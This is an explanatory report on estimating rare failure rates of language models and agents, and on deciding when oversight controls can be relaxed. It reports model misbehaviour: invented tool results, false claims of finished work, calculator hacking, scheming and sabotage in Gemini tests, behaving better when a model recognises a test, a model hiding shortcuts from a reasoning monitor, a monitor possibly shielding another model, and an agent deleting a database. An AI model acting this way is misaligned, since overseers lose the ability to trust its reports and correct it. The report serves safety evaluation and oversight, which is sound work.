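Six stages with a probability of one in ten each reach one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a program called RareTrap that applies this to responses that go on far too long, which waste computing time and money. It works as follows:

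1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and record the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of those responses sets the threshold for this stage.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts, 900 times in all, and reject any change that brings the response back below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of prompts until the threshold reaches the target, which was usually 20,000 tokens.

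For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the prompts passed the first threshold, a tenth of those passed the second, and a tenth of those passed the third. Of the prompts in the final set, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 responses, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one failure. The advantage grows with rarity, since six stages would take only 5,500 responses. The method also needs nothing but prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose inner workings they can't see.

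However, these are not the failure rates that users would experience. RareTrap generates its prompts by mapping random numbers onto the vocabulary of a small language model, which produces 40-token strings rather than prompts written by people. Eshra and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The measured rate can vary greatly with the source of the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced an overlong response to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of prompts built from that of another small model.

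The results are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts. The estimates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100% with one fixed source of prompts. Comparisons between commercial models are harder to interpret. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the 1 in 3,000 figure includes the filter's effect, and the rate without it could be much higher.

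The researchers ran RareTrap five times in each of four settings and compared the average with ordinary sampling. All four averages were within the 95% confidence interval. The researchers don't claim that RareTrap is accurate for rates lower than those they tested this way, and none of their runs used more than four stages. A six-stage run could in principle estimate a rate of one in a million, but the study doesn't show that the estimate would be right.

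### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Extreme-value methods can estimate the rate of rare failures without observing any. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns. An evaluator can fit such a pattern to the riskiest inputs in a test and extrapolate to the riskier inputs that a larger sample would contain.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, did this for language models. For each test query, they estimated the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted it into a score,

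score = −ln(−ln p)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

To forecast how likely the riskiest of n queries is to cause a failure, they found the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n and converted that score back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the single riskiest has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The test would probably produce no bad responses. Between those two probabilities, the base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. Extending the straight line shrinks it by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

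This method covers both sources of rarity, since it measures the luck in the output for each query and extrapolates over the queries. Jones and colleagues also used the fitted tail to calculate the chance of at least one failure in n queries,

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

which is closer to what a company needs to know before it removes a control. Even 10,000 queries with a risk of only 1 in 100,000 each add up to a 10% chance.

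The forecasts were tested on requests for dangerous information, using two Claude models and their base versions. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate how risky the riskiest query would be in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 34% were too low. Among forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

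In most of these tests, the researchers also replaced p with the probability of one fixed text, or of a keyword in it, because measuring how often a model gives any useful answer would have taken far more sampling. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the real probabilities with importance sampling. A forecast they fitted to 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

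### Forecasts that were too low for every model

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, but even then a small test may not contain every kind of query that matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on only the prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score reflected the probability that a response starts with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

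They divide the error into three parts:

- Noise comes from the luck of which inputs end up in the test. With the usual way of fitting the line, it makes forecasts slightly too high on average.
- Curvature matters when the true tail isn't a straight line. It can push the forecast in either direction.
- Missing kinds of input always make the forecast too low.

The third part is the most worrying for anyone deciding whether to relax a control. In one experiment, 0.15% of tasks are of a rare, risky kind. A test of 96 tasks usually contains none of them, while 1,920 tasks in later use contain about three. A line fitted to the 96 ordinary scores therefore gives no information about those three tasks, however well it fits.

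This may also explain why Jones and colleagues got better results. For each dangerous substance, they generated all their queries by giving one model a single instruction, so the queries were probably much more alike than real users' prompts. The tasks a company gives its agents are more like the real prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that represents later use. They forecast the highest scores in the larger set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. Training the model only to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6.

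A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore restricted training to corrections that would lower a task's risk. With this rule, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version, tested on the smallest Qwen3 model, kept the replies normal, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In one set, which the researchers chose because the original error was large, the forecast went from 1.8 orders of magnitude too low to within 0.3 orders of magnitude.

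A model trained on the score that evaluators use to judge it may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The score for the password game depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies per model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. That is reassuring for the password game, but a company would need a similar independent check for every new score. It would also need to be able to train the model and already have scores for many tasks, so the method is mainly an option for developers.

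### How each method can fail without warning

An importance sampling estimate can look precise and still miss most of the risk. Suppose an agent can lose a company's data by deleting the database or by overwriting the only backup, and each happens in 5 out of 10 million runs. The altered agent used for the test deletes the database in 10% of its runs but overwrites the backup in 1 out of 100 million. In 10,000 test runs, the evaluator would see about 1,000 deletions with similar weights and almost certainly no overwritten backup. The estimate would be half the true rate, and the evaluator would see no sign of the error in the data. If overwriting made up 99% of the risk, the estimate would be 100 times too low.

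The method is still unbiased, because an overwritten backup would have a weight of 50. In the rare test that included one, the estimate would jump to 0.5%, or 5,000 times the true rate. The average estimate over a huge number of tests would be correct, but nearly every individual estimate would be too low. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that stable weights don't prove that the altered model covers failures nobody has observed.

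| Method | Fails silently when | Partial check |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | The altered model seldom fails in one of the ways the original does | Compare estimates from several differently altered models |
| Importance sampling over inputs | The search settles on one group of failing inputs and misses another | Keep a large share of the inputs random |
| Subset simulation | Inputs that lead to failure look harmless in the early stages | Repeat the whole procedure from new random prompts |
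| Extreme-value extrapolation | The test lacks a rare, risky kind of input, or the tail curves upwards | Forecast a large set of known scores from a small part of it |

None of these checks can reveal a kind of failure that is missing from all the data. Random inputs, for example, find an overlooked group no faster than an ordinary test of the same size.

Subset simulation has particular trouble with sudden failures. A response gets longer gradually, so a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a sensible starting point when searching for one that produces 20,000. An agent that is about to delete a database may do nothing unusual until it issues the command. The early stages would then discard most of the dangerous inputs because nothing distinguishes them from safe ones. Yang and colleagues point out that a failure such as deleting important data is easy to define as a yes-or-no event but often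 has no natural score for how close a run came to it.

Grading errors cause the opposite mistake in importance sampling. An ordinary, harmless output has a weight of around 1, which is 100,000 times the weight of a typical failure in the earlier example. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless output among 10,000, the estimate rises from one in a million to about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator can catch such errors by reading the flagged runs with the largest weights.

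### From single responses to agents

The language-model tests described here all measured single responses or single tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. They give a formula for longer conversations, but it needs a simulated user and they haven't tried it. Yang and colleagues are motivated by the danger of agents deleting databases, but the longest outputs they tested were 50 tokens.

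In Schwarzer and Niekum's other experiment, the agent did act over many steps, but it was a small neural network, not a language model. It had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Their training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. With an added correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for their training and 26 for ordinary training. They could calculate the exact risk of each grid, which nobody can do for a coding task, but their training also worked with risks estimated from 1 to 16 attempts per grid.

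The main obstacle to using importance sampling on agents built on language models is that their runs are long. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one run, and small differences between the original and the altered model compound with each token. The weights stay manageable only if the two models behave almost identically except at a few decisive steps. Responses from tools and websites cause less trouble because they are equally likely for both models after the same actions. Their probabilities cancel out of the weight, so the evaluator doesn't need to know them.

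Importance sampling and subset simulation also cause failures on purpose. This is harmless when the failure is an overlong story, but a thousand attempts to break into another system could do harm, especially if the sandbox has a security flaw. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation for this reason, since it can work from near misses alone.

These obstacles are worth working on because the potential saving is large. At $5 a run, 10,000 runs of an altered agent would cost $50,000, compared with $15 million for three million clean runs. Such an estimate does not yet justify removing a control, because none of the studies above has checked one for a language-model agent.

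Kim and colleagues' program also lists the input values that cause most of the failures, and they suggest using the list to add safeguards. A company could already keep human review for tasks with those inputs and use ordinary tests to decide whether to relax it for the rest. This works even if the estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the test tasks resemble the agent's real work.

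## Predicting and measuring failure rates in real use

Reusing real work is the easiest way to make test tasks realistic. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations using an unreleased model and counts how often that model misbehaves. The resulting rate is a forecast that OpenAI can compare with the rate in real use after release.

### How Deployment Simulation works

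Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for it.
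5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the graders changed between steps 4 and 5, a difference between forecast and outcome could simply come from a new definition of failure.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as harassment or encouraging a delusion. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

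The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the method and froze revised forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

The sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary chat.

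### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation was good at predicting whether a known problem would get better or worse. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

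The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 category-model pairs, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, but using the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives about 0.87.

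| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat the assumption that nothing changes. It didn't. They scored each forecast rate p against the K failures found in N replies with

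score = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

where lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its loss on fabricated facts cancelled its large gain on tool results.

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't tell before release which rates will change that much, but can see where the forecast differs from the last measured rate. The GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the actual rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

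The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the forecast also predicted the wrong direction of change.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the failure rate in the replay and the rate in real use must come from the replay. The replay accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replay generated text through a different system from the one that serves users, and they have since fixed this. Until results from a later release confirm the improvement, predictions could still be off by a factor of 21.

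The audit for new misbehaviour has had one success. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model was released. The test was retrospective and covered a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find subtler ones.

### The detection floor

A new kind of failure has to appear several times before an audit is likely to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 conversations. In a sample of that size, a failure with a rate of 0.00286% occurs 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds of failure at or above this rate, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The lowest rate at which the audit can be expected to find new kinds of failure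 is therefore about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000 conversations.

For known kinds of misbehaviour, which need no discovery, OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Grader error raises both floors.

For a provider that runs a million tasks a day, a failure with a rate just below 0.003% would still happen almost 30 times a day. That may be tolerable for a false claim about a web search, but not for a deleted database. The researchers suggest lowering the floor by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, a form of importance sampling. This wouldn't help with failures that arise only from abilities that the old conversations never involved.

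### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's run, which may involve hundreds of tool calls, is much harder than replaying one reply. The files and websites the agent used have changed since the original run, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents, and gave the simulating model four aids:

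- the record of the original run, so that the same command gets the same answer, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually execute commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They then showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also roughly the same as in real use.

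Both checks are encouraging, but they don't cover the hardest case, a new kind of harmful action. The original record helps less when the new agent does something the old one never did, as is likely in that case. The team also forecast higher rates for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories of misbehaviour, but the paper doesn't compare those forecasts with the actual rates.

A company that uses agents could apply the same idea to its own records before it switches models. It would need to have stored what each tool returned as well as what the agent did.

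### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, predictions from the public data had an average error of a factor of 2.44 across three GPT-5 models, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public data predicted which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

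It was much weaker on the failures that matter most for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agentic work, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. That isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An independent auditor would need a public collection of agent runs to check an agent.

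### Tests that a model can recognize

A test underestimates a model's failure rate if the model behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for any mention of how others would check its work.

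| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Traditional alignment tests | About 100% | 1.2–27% | 62–76% |
| Traditional ability tests | 99–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Real conversations rarely contain such clues, and a replay leaves the user's words unchanged.

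The comparison makes the simulation look slightly better than it is, because the tests also differ in subject. Many of the alignment tests tempt the model to cheat or sabotage, while most ChatGPT conversations do not. A low average rate of suspicion doesn't show that the model stays unsuspicious in the rare conversations where misbehaviour would do real harm. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* pointed out that models tend to suspect a test when a tool throws an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation. The PocketOS deletion began with an unexpected error of this sort.

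Unrealistic tests can also make the measured failure rate too high. In one of Google's tests, a Gemini model summarized a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. The spreadsheet included a sentence about wiping the model's weights, a threat that few companies would put there. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that removing this sentence cut the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%.

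In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models seldom suspected a test, and they did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. Honeypot evaluations complement Deployment Simulation because they create dangerous opportunities that a random sample of conversations would rarely contain.

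### When the measured rate falls and the true rate rises

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a training run in which a monitor that read the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only actions and outputs. But this method works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing.

Google gave an example of how this can change when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. A shortcut here means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It was a small run and not part of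 any production model. Over the course of training:

- the use of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%
- signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, and mentioned 89 of the first group and 80 of the second. A monitor that recognizes only mentioned shortcuts would show a 10% improvement, and a simple count of suspicious words would show a 61% improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

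In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty, not training in general, caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

A lower measured failure rate is evidence of improvement only if the share of failures detected has stayed the same. Evaluators can check this by planting known failures again after each model update, including some in runs where the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the failure.

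Deployment Simulation has the same weakness. Its category for fabricated facts covers statements that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise, so a model that stopped writing down its doubts would score better without becoming more honest.

### Recording the failures that controls stop

After release, external controls create a different blind spot. A permission limit that blocks a deletion also removes the incident from the damage statistics. A company that counts only damage therefore learns little about how the agent would do without one of its controls. To find out, it has to log four kinds of event:

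- Blocked actions, such as a delete command that the agent's credentials didn't allow.
- Near misses, where an action could have caused harm but happened not to. An agent might search unrelated files for an access token and find one that has expired.
- Reversals, where someone restored a backup or cancelled a payment.
- Human corrections, where a reviewer rejected the agent's work or changed it before using it.

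People often fix small errors without reporting them. Comparing the agent's draft with the final version the company used can reveal many of those corrections.

Raw counts of blocked actions need interpretation. Suppose an agent's permission limits block 500 actions in a month. If 300 of those came from one run in which the agent kept retrying, they count as one failure when failures are counted by run. Others may have been harmless commands that the limits blocked needlessly. Someone has to read at least a random sample of the blocked actions and judge what would have happened if they had gone through. Recording whether a second control would have stopped each action is also useful.

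Even a complete log of blocked actions doesn't record what happens after each block. The agent may give up, ask for help or look for another way to do the same thing, and nobody can observe what it would have done next if the blocked command had worked.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, an agent receives real tasks but its actions don't take effect. A person or an older system does the work as usual, and the company compares the two results. For example, an agent that handles refunds could recommend a decision on every request for a month while staff continue to make the actual decisions. Someone then needs to review each disagreement, because the staff may have made the mistake.

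Shadow operation works well for single decisions but less well for long tasks. Once the agent does something different from the person, the real system no longer shows what the agent's action would have led to. The company then has to stop the comparison or simulate the rest of the task, which brings all the difficulties of simulated tools.

A company can also test a relaxed control in shadow mode, while the current control stays in place. For example, if it wants to drop approval for all changes to test systems, it can keep asking for approval but mark each request that the new rule would have let through. If staff approved 4,000 marked requests and rejected 6, the 6 rejected actions would have gone ahead under the new rule unless another control stopped them. The test takes almost no extra work and puts nobody at risk. However, it can't show how people or the agent would behave once the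 approvals were gone, and it counts only the mistakes that staff noticed.

### Estimating all failures from a random audit

Logs and monitors reveal only the failures that somebody or something caught. To estimate the rest, the company has to check a random sample of the runs that looked fine:

total failures ≈ confirmed failures among flagged runs + unflagged runs × share of audited runs that failed

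Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs in a month. The monitor flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm 200 of those as failures. Auditors then pick 2,000 of the other 99,000 runs at random and find 4 failures, or 0.2%. This suggests about 198 failures among the unflagged runs and 398 in all, so the monitor catches only about half.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four failures. The 95% confidence interval for failures in the unflagged runs is about 54 to 506, so the monitor could be catching between 28% and 79% of all failures. Even if the auditors had found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of almost 150 missed failures.

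The company can learn more from the same amount of auditing by checking a larger share of the risky runs. Each failure then counts as 1 divided by the chance that the auditors would pick that run. If they check 10% of the runs that touch production data and find 5 failures, those count as 50. If they check 1% of the other runs and find 1 failure, it counts as 100. The second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single failed run. Large weights cause the same problem in importance sampling.

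Auditors miss failures too. If two auditors check the same runs independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many they both missed:

total failures ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

If one auditor finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they found 25, so they probably both missed about 5. The real total is likely to be higher, because some failures are hard for anyone to spot, and two auditors who read the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same ones.

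Auditors should choose runs at random after each run ends, so that neither the agent nor the staff can know in advance which ones will be checked. This also gives some protection against strategic failures. Some damage appears only later, such as a backup that turns out to be empty, so auditors should also recheck a few old runs.

### Field data on approvals and interventions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is one of the largest studies of how people supervise agents. It covered Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and agents that customers had built on its models. New users let Claude Code act without asking them to approve each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

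The two trends are consistent. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing it and rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt the agent while it is working. The higher rate of interruptions among experienced users therefore doesn't show that the agent failed more often for them, and companies should compare intervention rates only between people who work under the same controls.

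Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate, a separate measure, suggests that staff intervened less because the agent's work had improved. The fall in interventions alone could also have meant that staff had stopped looking closely.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran a monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers. Most of the flagged incidents came from agents misunderstanding instructions, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Google used the findings to build a live monitor meant to catch unintended actions by its Gemini Spark agent, such as deleting data.

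These are only the incidents that the monitor flagged. Misunderstandings may be easy to spot while other failures go unnoticed. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that a monitoring model might protect another model by not reporting it. Unreported failures would be missing from both the alerts and the statistics, and a random audit by people would be one of the few ways to find them.

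A low rate of interventions is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the agent works well, that people trust it too much to check, or that they are tired of approving requests. Suppose reviewers at two companies each reject 1% of an agent's proposed actions. At the first company, 1% of the actions are wrong and the reviewers catch them all. At the second, 5% are wrong and the reviewers catch only one in five, so 4 wrong actions in every 100 proposed go through unnoticed.

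If both companies dropped their reviewers and no other control replaced them, an extra 1% of wrong actions would get through at each. The second company might therefore correctly conclude that its reviewers make little difference, but overlook the more important fact that its agent is wrong 5% of the time.

Planted mistakes can distinguish the two companies. If each adds 100 wrong actions to its approval queue, the first company's reviewers should reject nearly all of them and the second's about 20. Dividing each company's ordinary rejection rate by the share of planted actions its reviewers caught gives the true error rates of 1% and 5%. The planted actions have to be harmless even if approved, and they should be rare enough that reviewers don't start treating every odd request as a test.

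## Deciding whether a control can be relaxed

When failures cause only ordinary losses, a company can do a short calculation to decide whether its reviewers are worth their cost, using estimates of how often its agent fails and how many failures the reviewers catch. The calculation doesn't work when a single failure could be catastrophic, or when the agent behaves well only because it expects to be checked.

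### Comparing what a control costs with what it prevents

A control is worth keeping if

exposure × failure rate × share caught × loss per failure > cost of the control

The failure rate here is the rate the agent would have without this control. The share caught includes only failures that no other control would have stopped. The company should use the highest failure rate consistent with its data, not the best estimate. Otherwise, a week without failures would give a rate of zero, and every control would appear to have no benefit.

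Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a month. In 5,000 of them it can do something irreversible, such as sending a large payment abroad. A review costs $3 per task and catches 80% of failures.

| Per month | Irreversible tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Failures without review | 5 | 5 |
| Loss per failure | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss that review prevents | $800,000 | $4,000 |
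| Cost of review | $15,000 | $285,000 |

The company should keep reviewing the irreversible tasks and stop reviewing the others, which would save it $281,000 a month. It would miss this if it looked only at the totals, because reviewing all 100,000 tasks costs $300,000 and prevents $804,000 of losses, which makes reviewing every task look worthwhile.

Using upper limits doesn't change the decision. If the 5 failures among the other tasks come from a single month's count, the 95% upper limit is about 10.5 failures a month. Review would then prevent $8,400 of losses, still a small fraction of its cost.

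The upper limit matters more when the company has seen no failures at all. The failure rate at which a review exactly pays for itself is

break-even rate = cost per task / (share caught × loss per failure)

Review of the other tasks could end if their failure rate were below 1 in 267, and their actual rate is far lower, at 1 in 19,000. For the irreversible tasks, the threshold is about 1 in 53,000. A month without failures in those 5,000 tasks would rule out only rates above about 3 in 5,000, so it couldn't justify ending their review. That would take 160,000 tasks without a failure, or 32 months of work, and failures caught by the reviewers would still count.

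The company also has to put each task in the right group. PocketOS lost its database during a routine staging task that most companies would have considered harmless. If about 1,760 of the 95,000 other tasks (just under 2%) were as risky as the irreversible ones, reviewing the whole group would pay for itself. Sorting tasks by what the agent's credentials allow it to do is therefore safer than sorting them by what someone asked it to do.

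### A control's value depends on the model

The calculation needs repeating whenever the model changes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of its agents in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval.

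| Rate of misaligned outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy reduced the overall rate by 10.8 percentage points for Sol but by only 0.4 for Astra. For Astra, it still prevented more than a third of unauthorized transactions, but it did not reduce data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go). A company that switched from Sol to Astra could therefore keep the confirmations for payments and look for a different control for data, rather than conclude from the overall rate that the interruptions were no longer worth it.

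These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult. The policy is an instruction, so it works only if the agent follows it.

### Catastrophic losses and harm to others

An average loss is a good guide only if the company survives long enough for losses to average out. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of causing a $50 million loss that would bankrupt the company. A control that prevents this loss costs $15,000 a month, three times the average loss of $5,000 a month. But without the control, the company has a 1.2% chance of going bankrupt over ten years. Many owners would pay the $15,000 for the same reason they buy insurance.

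Using the upper limit on the failure rate doesn't solve this problem. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is 1 in 1,000, and multiplying that by $50 million gives a possible loss of $50,000 per run. By this formula, almost any control is worth its price. That result mostly reflects how little testing the company has done and is weak evidence of how dangerous the agent is.

The formula also leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. In the earlier example, suppose each failure among the other tasks costs the company $1,000 but does $100,000 of harm to customers by exposing their private records. Counting only its own losses, the company should drop the review. When customers' losses are included, the review prevents $404,000 of harm and costs $285,000, so the company should keep it. At PocketOS, the rental firms and their customers bore part of the damage, though they had no say in how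 the company controlled its agent.

### Controls that miss the same failures

If two controls each catch 90% of harmful actions, the number out of 1,000 that gets through depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| | Both controls | One control | No controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Identical misses | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

If both controls miss the same harmful actions, the company can drop either one without any effect, but not both. It could easily drop both by mistake if two departments each evaluate their own control. Each would correctly find that its control adds nothing while the other is in place, and if both then dropped their controls, all 1,000 harmful actions would get through. A company should therefore relax one control at a time and recalculate the value of the rest.

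To measure how much the two controls' misses overlap, the company can run the same planted failures through both. If each control misses about 20 of 200 planted failures, about 2 would get past both controls with independent misses, and about 20 with identical misses.

### Why strategic failure defeats the calculation

To use the formula, the company needs the failure rate without the control, but it mostly observes the agent with the control in place. If all the failures are random errors, the company can estimate that rate from the failures the control caught.

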